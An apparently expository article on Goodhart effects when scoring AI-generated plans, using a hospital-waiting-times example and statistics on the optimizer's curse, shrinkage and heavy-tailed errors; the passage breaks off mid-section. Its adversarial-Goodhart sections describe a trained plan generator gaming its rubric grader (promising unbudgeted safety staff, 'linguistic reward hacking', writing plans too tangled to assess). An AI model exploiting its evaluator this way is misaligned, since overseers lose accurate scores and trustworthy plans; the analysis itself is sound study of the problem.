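# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in scoring AI-generated plans

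## How AI-generated plans are scored, and four ways the scores mislead

Goodhart effects are the ways a measure stops being a good guide once people use it to choose or act. They are named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control. In artificial intelligence, these effects can arise when an AI system proposes many plans for a task, an evaluator scores each one, and the highest-scoring plan goes forward. That plan can turn out worse than its score suggested. Noise in the scores may have lifted it to the top (regressional Goodhart). It may be so unusual that the evaluator cannot judge it (extremal Goodhart). It may change a measured quantity without improving what that quantity stands for (causal Goodhart). The system that wrote it may also have exploited the evaluator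 (adversarial Goodhart).

### Scoring a plan before anyone acts on it

The surest way to test a plan is to carry it out, but for most important plans that is too slow, too expensive or impossible to undo. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They acknowledge that the ideal evaluation would be to run the proposed experiments. But many open-ended scientific questions have no simulator, and in medicine learning by trial and error raises ethical concerns, especially early in training, when the plans may still be flawed. They therefore evaluated the plans without running the experiments, much as academic supervisors criticise a student's plan before the student starts work on it.

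Suppose a regional health authority wants to shorten waits in its emergency departments and asks a language model for plans, and the model returns a hundred. Some add nurses in the evening, some speed up blood tests, and some send patients with minor injuries to a clinic next door. The authority cannot test them all in its hospitals to see which works. Even one trial would require months of new staff rotas and could permanently harm patients.

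The language model in this example is the *plan generator*. The *evaluator* is whatever assigns a plan its *score*, U, before the authority carries the plan out. The *outcome value*, V, is how good the results would be if the authority did carry it out. Good results here mean patients treated in time, few complications and staff who do not resign. If U and V share a scale from 0 to 100, the *scoring error* is U minus V, so a plan with a score of 85 and an outcome value of 70 has an error of 15. Nobody knows V when choosing a plan. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) also distinguishes a proxy score from a "true quality" that in practice no one can compute. It treats the evaluator as a separate component of the system because any gain a developer reports depends on how closely the score matches true quality.

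An *indicator* is a measured quantity in the world that stands in for the outcome, such as the waiting time that a hospital's computer records. It differs from the score, which is a number assigned to the plan itself. Evaluators often score a plan by guessing how it would change the indicator, so the score can mislead if the guess is wrong or if the indicator doesn't track the outcome.

Akhbari sorts evaluators by mechanism into program code, language-model judges, people and simulators. For the health authority, the obvious choice is a panel of emergency physicians and managers. Their judgement is probably the best available, but it is certainly the scarcest. Goel and colleagues spent 225 hours of expert time on one human study, and reserved experts for the final evaluation because of the cost.

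Grading with a language model is far cheaper. The model checks each plan against a *rubric*, a list of requirements. Goel and colleagues' grader used ten requirements for each research goal. For each requirement, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated (vague proposals, overlooked flaws, needless cost and so on). A requirement counted as satisfied only if there were no violations, and the plan's score was the fraction of requirements satisfied. *Idea2Plan* (2025) describes a judge that grades research plans one section at a time, in five calls, because a whole plan can exceed the model's input limit. The program then combines the section scores. A judge that works this way could miss a contradiction between the staffing and budget sections.

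A *reward model* is a neural network trained on people's comparisons between answers to score answers in line with their preferences. It produces scores quickly but without reasons. A simulator computes a plan's consequences instead of scoring its text. Glia, one of the systems in Akhbari's survey, writes scheduling rules for a cluster of graphics processors, and its simulator returns the mean time to complete a request. A queueing model of an emergency department could similarly simulate patient flow, but only for the parts of the hospital that its builders included.

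### How hard the selection pushes

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a procedure selects, searches or trains for high scores. The mildest form is choosing among samples, as in *best-of-n*, where the generator writes n plans independently and the authority keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator does not change, and it does not use one plan's score to write another.

In a search loop, the scores determine which plans the generator revises. For example, the evaluator might score twenty plans, the generator rewrites the best few, the evaluator scores the rewrites, and this repeats until the budget runs out. AIRA₂, an automated researcher for machine-learning problems that Akhbari describes, picks a high-ranking earlier solution as a parent and gives it to a worker to refine. About 15 percent of the time, the worker gets two parents to combine. Akhbari points out that the total number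 of candidates scored is what matters in such a loop, so spreading a budget over more generations does not necessarily make the search safer.

Training also changes the generator. Goel and colleagues had their generator write several plans for the same goal, scored them, and adjusted it so that plans scoring above their group's average became more likely. Only the grader had access to the rubric, but thousands of rounds of scores still carry a good deal of information about which plans the grader scores highly, and the generator retains that information after training ends.

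One common yardstick for these procedures is *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of chosen plans has moved from the distribution the generator started with. For each chosen plan, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the procedure is to deliver it than the bare generator was, and average this over the chosen plans. Zero means that selection has changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a simple formula, which *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives:

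KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be the fraction of the generator's plans that score below a given plan. Keeping the highest-scoring of n plans multiplies that plan's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winning plans, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for ten plans, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. To reach 10 nats, the authority would need about 60,000 plans.

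*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, and the true value can be lower. For example, if a generator writes the same plan every time, the true divergence is zero however many copies the authority collects. The bound is close to the true value for long texts, which almost never repeat.

*BoNBoN Alignment* also gives the probability that the best of n samples outscores a single fresh one as n/(n + 1), or 99 percent for a hundred plans. Each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the top score, so the fresh one wins once in n + 1 times. The probability would be the same if the evaluator assigned scores at random, so it measures success on U, not on V.

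More optimization pressure therefore always raises the score, but it may not improve the outcome. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which further increases in the score lower the outcome value. To detect it without carrying out the plans, developers use a *held-out evaluator*, a second evaluator that checks plans but plays no part in selecting them or training on them.

### The four effects

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, proposed the four categories in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms by which a proxy fails when it is optimized. David Manheim, a policy researcher, then helped him turn the post into a paper (MIRI, *New paper*, 2018). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds simple models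 and a number of sub-cases.

**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting for a proxy selects for the true goal and also for the difference between the two. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the score equals the outcome value plus normally distributed noise. Suppose thirty of the authority's hundred plans are about equally good, ordinary mixes of evening staffing and faster laboratory work. A language-model judge scores the same plan slightly differently on different readings, so the winner among the thirty is likely to be one that it happened to score generously. The authority gets a decent plan that does worse than its score predicted, by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are and how many plans competed.

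**Extremal Goodhart.** When the proxy takes an extreme value, the situation can differ from the ordinary ones in which people observed the proxy's link to the goal. Suppose past reforms shortened emergency visits by at most fifteen minutes, and each cut was good for patients. The top-scoring plan now caps every visit at forty minutes, which is too short for some test results to come back. Waits do fall, but doctors send people home with undetected heart attacks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of this failure. The evaluator may rely on a simplified rule that was accurate enough in the familiar range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

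In **causal Goodhart**, the proxy correlates with the goal but lacks the right causal path to it, so raising the proxy may not improve the goal. Hospitals with short recorded waits tend to give prompt care because good staffing produces both. A plan that stations a greeter at the door to log a "first contact" within five minutes of arrival would sharply reduce the recorded wait, but patients would wait as long as before to see a doctor. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant metric manipulation and give the example of a teacher who changes grades.

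In **adversarial Goodhart**, an agent with a different goal shapes the plans, using what it knows about the evaluator. Garrabrant says that optimizing a proxy gives adversaries a reason to tie their own goal to it. Suppose the authority's rubric requires each plan to protect patient safety during the changeover, and the authority has trained its generator for many rounds on marks from this rubric. The generator now writes into every plan that a senior nurse will oversee safety throughout, but no plan includes a budget line for the nurse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that meet a rubric's literal wording but violate its intent, and attributes them to the ambiguity of requirements written in ordinary language.

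Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the four effects by what each needs in order to occur. The regressional and extremal effects need only selection, the causal effect needs someone to intervene in the world, and the adversarial effect needs a second agent. The health authority selects when it scores a hundred plans and intervenes when it carries one out, so it is open to all four. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal effect, since most AI did not act in settings where it would be a problem, but a system that writes plans for a hospital to follow is such an example.

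Garrabrant gives a planning example of adversarial Goodhart. Someone whose complicated goal includes getting to Mars runs a complicated search for a plan that is likely to get them there. Adversaries inside the search process may propose building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that gets the person to Mars but also kills them. This plan scores very well because the measure covers only the likelihood of reaching Mars, not the harm.

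His tentative remedy was to pick a very simple proxy, such as reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimize it as hard as possible. Any baggage would then add time, so a plan without it would score higher. For example, building a superintelligence may well take longer than following direct instructions for a rocket. But he added that the fastest plan would probably include accelerations that no human could survive and nanobots that never switch off, so the traveller would still die, through extremal Goodhart. He acknowledged that this was not a good remedy, only the one he had. The example is brief and speculative, but it shows that a defence against one effect can worsen another.

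### Objections and rival schemes

Critics of the taxonomy have asked whether regressional Goodhart is Goodhart's law at all. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, yet the best player may be 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person would probably not play as well. The critics reply that a random 7-footer is still, on average, a better player than a random person of 6 feet 3. Height was an imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected on it and is no worse a guide among the very tall, so the relationship has not collapsed. On this view, the "effect" is just that an imperfect measure leads to imperfect choices, and a definition of Goodhart's law wide enough to include it would cover almost everything.

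*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) offers a partial answer for the case where the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. As the threshold on the measure rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the cases above it shrinks to zero, while the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The measure loses its power to tell the top candidates apart, but selecting for higher scores still helps, a pattern the paper calls "benign". The critics seem right that regressional Goodhart is a different sort of problem from the other three, though the authority will still be disappointed in its winning plan. Garrabrant rates the regressional kind the most benign of the four and considers the adversarial kind the main mechanism behind the original law. Manheim and Garrabrant also acknowledge in a historical note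 that their categories do not match what Goodhart and his contemporaries discussed.

The complaint about the adversarial category is more serious. The category is very broad, and it overlaps with the others because its definition mentions agents while theirs mention statistical or causal relationships. Manheim and Garrabrant say that other agents do their damage through the regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms. If a generator learned from its training that greeters at the door earn high marks, the greeter plan would be both causal and adversarial. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* reports difficulty classifying the effects of power. People defer to someone who acts with high status, which distorts what that person hears, but no one is explicitly hostile, and the case felt more regressional than adversarial. A generator that drifts towards flattering phrases under training,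 without any identifiable intention, is hard to classify for the same reason.

Several later works divide the agent-driven cases more finely. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", the agent shifts effort from what a fixed evaluator does not check to what it does. In the "Campbell regime", the agent weakens the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. (The American social scientist Donald Campbell had warned that indicators used for decisions invite corruption.) In the hospital example, a generator in the Goodhart regime would polish the sections that carry marks, while one in the Campbell regime would write plans too tangled for the panel to follow. The paper labels its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead sorts exploits by the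 level at which they occur: features, representations, the evaluator or the surrounding environment.

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a more ambitious replacement. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram that specifies which variables influence each other, by what functions, and with what random variation. Causal Goodhart is then an error about structure, extremal Goodhart is a special case of an error about function, and adversarial Goodhart is a case where the environment changed between learning and acting. This scheme is tidier but handles adversarial Goodhart less well, because a generator that adapts to the evaluator will keep adapting after the authority has corrected its diagram. Mateusz briefly notes that precautions against random noise are likely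 to fail when an opponent has picked the noise.

Mathematicians have mostly classified Goodhart effects by their results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add the benign case. These classes have exact definitions, unlike Garrabrant's. The authority can use them to judge how much damage to expect, but not to decide what to repair.

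The four categories remain useful for choosing a remedy because Garrabrant gave different advice for each. If the only problem is noise in the score (regressional Goodhart), the authority should still choose the highest-scoring plan but expect it to do less well than its score suggests. Under extremal Goodhart, it should instead choose a high-scoring plan that resembles familiar ones. Neither policy rules out the plan to put a greeter at the door, which is familiar enough to pass. To catch that causal Goodhart effect, the authority has to check whether shortening the recorded wait leads to faster treatment. For adversarial Goodhart, where the generator exploits its evaluator, Garrabrant suggested little beyond keeping the measure secret, and he did not expect that to work against a superintelligent adversary.

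The right advice depends on identifying the right effect, and a bad outcome alone doesn't show which effect caused it. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the effects often occur together, and separating them takes deliberate tests. A fresh score from a held-out evaluator will usually expose a plan that won by chance. But if that evaluator uses the same rubric and also equates short recorded waits with good care, it will give the greeter plan full marks again.

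## Noise in the scores and the overestimated winner

Suppose the health authority finds an evaluator with no systematic faults. It does not favor long or confident plans, and its errors on any given plan average zero. The authority collects a hundred plans, picks the one with the highest score and budgets for the improvement that the score implies. On average, the chosen plan will still deliver less improvement than the authority budgeted for. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is a pure case of regressional Goodhart, because noise is the only thing wrong with the scores.

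### Why an unbiased score still disappoints

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and the estimate for each is drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two alternatives, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. More alternatives mean more chances of a large positive error, although each extra one adds less than the one before.

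Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that requires neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Let W be the plan with the highest score and B the plan that is truly best. Then

U(W) − V(W) ≥ U(W) − V(B) ≥ U(B) − V(B)

The first inequality holds because no plan is worth more than B, and the second because no plan scores higher than W. The last term is B's scoring error. Noise in the scores doesn't affect which plan is B, so B's error averages zero like any other plan's. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise ever lifts another plan's score above B's.

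The disappointment is worst when all the plans are equally good, since the scores then differ only by their errors. Smith and Winkler also simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look too small. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures. When the true values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average (the original paper had 0.22). At two standard deviations apart, the decision maker picks the best alternative 92 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21. So even an authority that usually picks the best plan should expect the chosen plan's true value to be lower than its score.

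Selecting the top-scoring plan leads to less overestimation when the plans share the same errors. Smith and Winkler mention studies of different ways to develop an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there. In their illustration, which Ben-Haim's notes include, two alternatives are equally good and each estimate is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the decision maker then picks an overestimated alternative. If the errors always match, this happens only half the time and the average error is zero. In the hospital case, a forecast of too few winter patients might raise the scores of all hundred plans by about the same amount. The authority would then expect too much of its plan, but selection would not be the cause.

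*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the decision maker still chooses well and goes wrong only in estimating what the choice is worth. In its example, someone picks the better-looking of two options at each of many branches of a decision tree, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree. Suppose the authority runs twelve hospitals and chooses between two equally good plans for each. It cannot choose badly, but the winning scores are too high by 0.56 SDs on average, and these errors add up across the twelve hospitals instead of cancelling out.

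### How much of a high score is value

Scores are "unbiased" if, among plans of a given value, they average out to that value. The authority instead needs to know the average value of plans with a given score. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about the paper, quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation that this is a matter of "proper conditioning". The decision maker knows the estimates when choosing but not the true values, so among plans with a given estimate, the true values have to average out to that estimate.

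For normal distributions the answer is a simple formula. Let the values of the generator's plans have mean μ and variance Var(V), and let the scoring error have mean zero and be independent of value. Since U = V + error, the covariance of V and U is just Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(error). Now define

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

With this k, the quantity V − kU has zero covariance with U. Normal variables of this kind are independent if their covariance is zero, so V − kU has the same average, (1 − k)μ, at every score. Adding kU back gives

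E[V | U] = μ + k(U − μ)

The *shrinkage factor* k is the share of a plan's scored lead over the average that the authority should expect to be real. If the evaluator makes no errors, k is 1. If its errors vary far more than the plans' true values do, k is close to 0 and a high score is almost no evidence that a plan is better than average.

If μ = 0 and both SDs equal 1, then k is one half and the scores have an SD of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a hundred draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning plan scores about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55 and is worth about half of that, 1.77. The best plan among the hundred is worth 2.51 on average.

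| Plans scored | Winner's score | Winner's value | Value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from 1.09 to 2.72 down the table, but the true value grows by exactly as much. More selection therefore still helps here, and an authority that stopped at ten plans for fear of the optimizer's curse would get a worse plan on average. The formula doesn't include the number of plans, so a plan that scores 3.55 is worth 1.77 on average whether it beat ninety-nine others or was the only one the authority asked for. Having more plans only makes it more likely that the winner will score that high.

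Further gains require scoring many more plans. Going from a hundred plans to ten thousand adds only 0.95 to the winner's value. Halving the SD of the error would raise k to 0.8 and bring the winner's value among a hundred plans to 2.24. The noisier evaluator would have to score roughly eight hundred plans to match that.

### When some plans are harder to score than others

*Goodhart Taxonomy* advises choosing the plan with the highest score despite the noise. This is right if the evaluator is equally unsure about every plan, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order. But an experienced emergency physician can judge a plan to add evening nurses far more accurately than a plan to replace the triage desk with software that no hospital has tried.

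Suppose both kinds of plan have values with mean 0 and SD 1. The scoring error has an SD of 2 for novel plans, so k is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. It has an SD of 0.5 for routine plans, so k is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. On average, a novel plan that scores 3 is worth 0.6, and a routine plan that scores 2 is worth 1.6. The novel plan would need a score of 8 to match the routine one.

Selection makes this worse, because plans with noisy scores take up most of the top ranks. With fifty plans of each kind, the highest-scoring novel plan has, on average, a score of about 5.0 and a value of 1.0, while the highest-scoring routine plan has a score of 2.5 and a value of 2.0. The authority would nearly always pick the novel plan and get about half the value the routine one would have provided.

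*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, simulated the same problem for charities. The true effects had an SD of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Fifteen "grounded" charities had estimates with an error SD of 50 lives, and fifteen "speculative" ones had an error SD of 200. Over ten thousand runs, the charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time, and in most runs it was the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate. Shrinking each estimate by its own factor did even better, because a speculative charity could still win if its estimate was high enough. With this method, the donor chose a grounded charity 90 percent of the time and was right in about three-quarters of runs.

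As titotal points out, the shrinkage factor depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so if novel plans also vary more in value, their scores deserve more trust. If the values of novel plans had an SD of 2 instead of 1, their shrinkage factor would rise to 0.5, and the plan that scored 3 would be worth 1.5, almost as much as the routine one. An authority that correctly expects a few novel plans to be far better than any routine plan therefore has reason to give novel plans' high scores more weight.

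### Where the prior comes from

The formula is a simple case of Bayesian updating. The authority starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for how good such plans are before anyone scores them, and combines it with each score, weighting the score by its reliability. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking the alternatives by the resulting averages, and show that this removes the expected disappointment.

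Critics object that nobody has the prior. Ben-Haim, after setting out the Bayesian remedy, asks where the decision maker is supposed to get these distributions. Smith and Winkler's guarantee holds only if the prior is right. If the authority assumes that plan values have an SD of 1 when it is really 0.5, and the error SD is 1, the winner of a hundred plans will score about 2.80. The authority will forecast a value of 1.40 and get 0.56. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when there is selection. (The winner's curse is the same effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the prize is worth.)

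One reply is to estimate the prior from the scores themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. Suppose the authority's hundred scores have a variance of 2. The authority asks the evaluator to score every plan again, and the differences between first and second scores also have a variance of 2. Each difference contains two independent errors, so a single error has a variance of 1. That leaves a variance of 1 for the plans' values, so k is one half. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), at Meta, use empirical Bayes for online experiments, where companies tend to launch the versions that tested best and then overestimate their effects. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the results less dependent on the prior.

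Meta can calculate a standard error from the data in a randomized experiment, but the health authority's second reading by a language-model judge shows only how much the judge varies between readings. If the judge overrates the same confident plan both times, the calculation counts the repeated error as value, and k comes out too high. As titotal notes, a wrong assumption or an arithmetic mistake in the evaluation can cause the optimizer's curse just as random errors can. The best evidence would be a record of predicted and actual results for many past plans, but the cases with good records tend to be the ones where uncertainty was already low.

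I find in practice people often settle for something rougher.

According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse and argues that its close scrutiny of each charity already reduces the problem. titotal is only partly persuaded, since two charities can receive equal scrutiny and still differ greatly in how uncertain their estimates are. However, GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. This multiplier works like a shrinkage factor based on judgement.

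A rough prior is often enough to choose between plans, even if it is too rough to set a budget. The novel plan that scores 3 is a better choice than the routine plan that scores 2 only if the SD of plan values is above about 2.7, so the authority doesn't need to know whether the SD is 0.8 or 1.5. Refusing to pick a prior doesn't avoid the question, because taking every score at face value means setting k to 1, which is right only if the evaluator makes no errors or plan values vary without limit. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against precise corrections than against shrinking uncertain scores at all.

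Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable outcome and chooses the plan with the largest margin for error, meaning how far its estimate can be too high, relative to its uncertainty, without the outcome falling below that minimum. With a minimum of 1, the novel plan has a margin of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and the routine plan has a margin of (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2, so the routine plan wins. With a minimum of 1.9, the novel plan wins with a margin of 0.55 against 0.2 for the routine plan. The method still depends on knowing how uncertain each score is, and it doesn't forecast what the chosen plan will achieve.

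### Rare but very large errors

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, in which very large ones almost never occur. Now suppose that the evaluator misreads one plan in a thousand, whatever its quality, and gives it a score of 20. All other plans are as in the table, with both SDs equal to 1. In this case, noise alone can produce overoptimization. Among ten plans a misread one rarely turns up, and the winner is worth about 1.08 on average. Among a hundred, the average rises to 1.60. Among a thousand, a misread plan wins 63 percent of the time, and the average falls to 0.84. Among ten thousand, a misread plan wins almost every time, so the winner is worth little more on average than a plan the authority chose at random.

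The difference lies in the *tails* of the distributions, the parts far from the centre. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error might make it only four times rarer. If value and error are both normal, a very high score most likely comes from a good plan with an error that raised its score further, but if the error has a much heavier tail than the value, the score most likely comes from an ordinary plan with an enormous error.

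El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case that lies between these. A plan's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its error follows an exponential distribution, which is always positive and has a tail heavier than the normal but lighter than a power law. The relative odds of two exponential errors depend only on the difference between them, so among scores above 1, a score of 5 is no better evidence of a good plan than a score of 3. The winner's expected value rises at first and then levels off, at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1 and at about 0.58 if the average error is 1, which is barely better than the 0.5 expected of a random plan.

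For heavier tails, a rough rule is that selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half the candidates. Picking the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, so a high correlation across ordinary plans is weak evidence that hard selection is safe. A modest correlation does not prove that hard selection is dangerous, however. In the table of normal scores, the correlation is only 0.71, so under this rule any selection could be counterproductive, yet selecting one plan in ten thousand still helps.

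Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible results by the tails of value and error, and by whether the two are independent:

| Value | Scoring error | What happens as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Light tail | Light tail (normal, value varies more than error) | Benign: the score loses its correlation with value among top plans, but expected value keeps rising |
| Heavy tail | Light tail, independent of value | No Goodhart effect: the score stays informative and value approaches its maximum |
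| Light tail | Heavy tail, independent of value | Weak: expected value stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Light tail | Heavy tail, largest for the worst plans | Strong: expected value falls to its minimum |
| Heavy tail | Heavy tail, independent of value | Depends on the shapes of the two tails |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect strong when score and value are negatively correlated among the top plans, but Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the expected value falls to its minimum. The same heavy-tailed error can therefore produce an effect that is strong by the first definition and weak by the second.

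The condition in the first row, that value varies more than error, matters when the two are related. If they are normal with covariance c, the shrinkage factor becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(error) + 2c). If value has variance 1, error has variance 4 and c = −1.5, the error tends to be higher for worse plans. The factor is then −0.25, so a higher score predicts a worse plan even though both distributions have light tails.

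Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong effect combines that kind of dependence with heavy tails. The lowest possible value is zero, and worse plans tend to have larger errors. As the selection threshold rises, a growing share of the plans above it are nearly worthless. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail speeds up the decline in the selected plans' value, because the few large errors that remain come from even worse plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a more extreme setting in which the expected value falls without limit, even though the error has a mean of zero and the same variance for every plan, and only the thickness of its tail depends on the plan's value.

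Developers who train a generator often try to limit such damage with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points from the score in proportion to the KL divergence between the trained generator and the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that the penalty can fail. As Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise the result, if the scores have a heavy tail, there is always a generator with an arbitrarily high average score, a small penalty and low true value.

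Suppose, for example, that errors larger than x occur with probability 1/x², whatever the plan's value. One plan in a hundred million then has an error above 10,000. If a generator is changed to write one of these extreme plans 1 percent of the time and its usual plans otherwise, its average score rises by at least about 100, but its average value does not change. Its KL divergence from the original is only 0.13 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from picking the higher-scoring of two plans. If the scores were normal with an SD of 1.41, the same 0.13 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.7. The theorem shows only that such a generator exists. Training would still have to find plans that the original almost never writes.

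Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how often real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that the strong effect is plausibly the default under strong optimization, since the favourable cases depend on narrow conditions, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is easier to accept than the first. In the example of the misread plans, a test on a hundred plans would probably contain no misread plan, so the authority would have no warning of what happens at a thousand. But the theorems describe what happens as selection increases without limit, and they don't establish whether an authority choosing among a hundred plans is near the point where selection starts to do harm.

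### Scores with a ceiling

Many evaluators use a scale that stops at 10. Goel and colleagues' grader uses ten requirements, so it has only eleven possible scores. Such a scale has no long upper tail, and many plans may tie at the top.

In the example where both SDs equal 1, suppose the evaluator now gives a 10 to every plan that would have been in the top 5 percent on an unlimited scale. With a hundred plans, about five tie at 10. If the authority draws lots among them, the chosen plan is worth 1.46 on average, compared with 1.77 on the unlimited scale. With ten thousand plans, about five hundred tie, and the chosen plan is still worth 1.46 on average, compared with 2.72 on the unlimited scale. Once the authority has a few plans with full marks, requesting more does not raise the average value of the one it chooses.

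The ceiling reduces the benefit of selection, but it also limits the harm from rare, very large errors. If the evaluator misreads one plan in a thousand and gives it a 10, that plan has no advantage over the others that scored 10. Only about 2 percent of the tied plans are misread, so the chosen plan is worth 1.43 on average however many plans the authority collects. On the unlimited scale, a misread plan would almost always win among ten thousand plans.

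This protection depends on how the authority breaks the tie. Drawing lots preserves the protection. If the authority instead picks the plan that promises the largest cut in waiting times, the promise becomes a second score, with its own errors and no upper limit. Asking for marks out of 100 helps only if the evaluator can tell the tied plans apart. Scoring each tied plan several more times and averaging the results is a better test, because a plan that got its 10 from one lucky reading will usually fall behind.

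## Unusual plans, where the link between score and quality breaks

Evaluators are most prone to consistent errors on plans unlike any they have learned from, and scoring a plan repeatedly does not remove these errors. Selecting for high scores tends to rank such plans at the top, an effect called extremal Goodhart.

Every evaluator has a range within which its scores are reliable. For an emergency physician, the range is roughly the reforms she has seen hospitals try. For a reward model, it is the kinds of answers people compared to train it, and for a simulator, it is the conditions under which its builders checked it against real patient flow. Most of the generator's plans will probably fall inside the range, so a check on a random sample will make the evaluator look reliable. But a plan usually gets an exceptional score only if its projected results are exceptional, and few past reforms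 had such projections, so the top-scoring plans are more likely to fall outside the range.

An evaluator can misjudge unfamiliar plans even when nobody is selecting for high scores. If the health authority took over a hospital on a remote island and its evaluator misjudged every plan for that hospital, that would be an ordinary failure to generalise. It would be extremal Goodhart if the search for high scores had led to the unfamiliar plans.

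### How the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes and give a short formula for each. In the one they call model insufficiency, the measure M equals the goal G plus an extra term that depends on the situation and is small in the familiar range. In their machine-learning example, a developer fits a simple curve because the higher-order terms hardly matter in the observed data, but selection then moves to a region where those terms matter a great deal.

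Suppose that cutting the average emergency visit by t minutes is worth t − t²/80 points. Past reforms cut at most fifteen minutes, and the evaluator learned from them to award one point per minute. This overestimates a five-minute cut by 0.3 points and a fifteen-minute cut by 2.8, errors that are easy to mistake for noise. But the true value peaks at 20 points for a forty-minute cut and falls to zero for an eighty-minute cut, which the evaluator scores at 80.

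The other cause is a change in regime, where the goal equals M + x when M is below some threshold and M + y when M is above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. The earlier plan to cap every visit at forty minutes crosses such a threshold if a blood test takes sixty.

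The two causes need different fixes. Careful measurement of past reforms could show that the benefit of shorter visits was already levelling off, and a better curve would then correct the score. But no amount of data on two-hour visits would show the break at sixty minutes, so someone has to know how long the blood test takes and think to ask whether a shorter visit leaves time for it.

### A good evaluator and too many plans

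In a mathematical example from Garrabrant, the score correlates well with value. More selection helps at first, but very strong selection undoes the gain. Score and value follow a normal distribution with a positive correlation, but a plan's combined distance from the average is limited, so all possible plans lie inside a circle on a graph of value against score.

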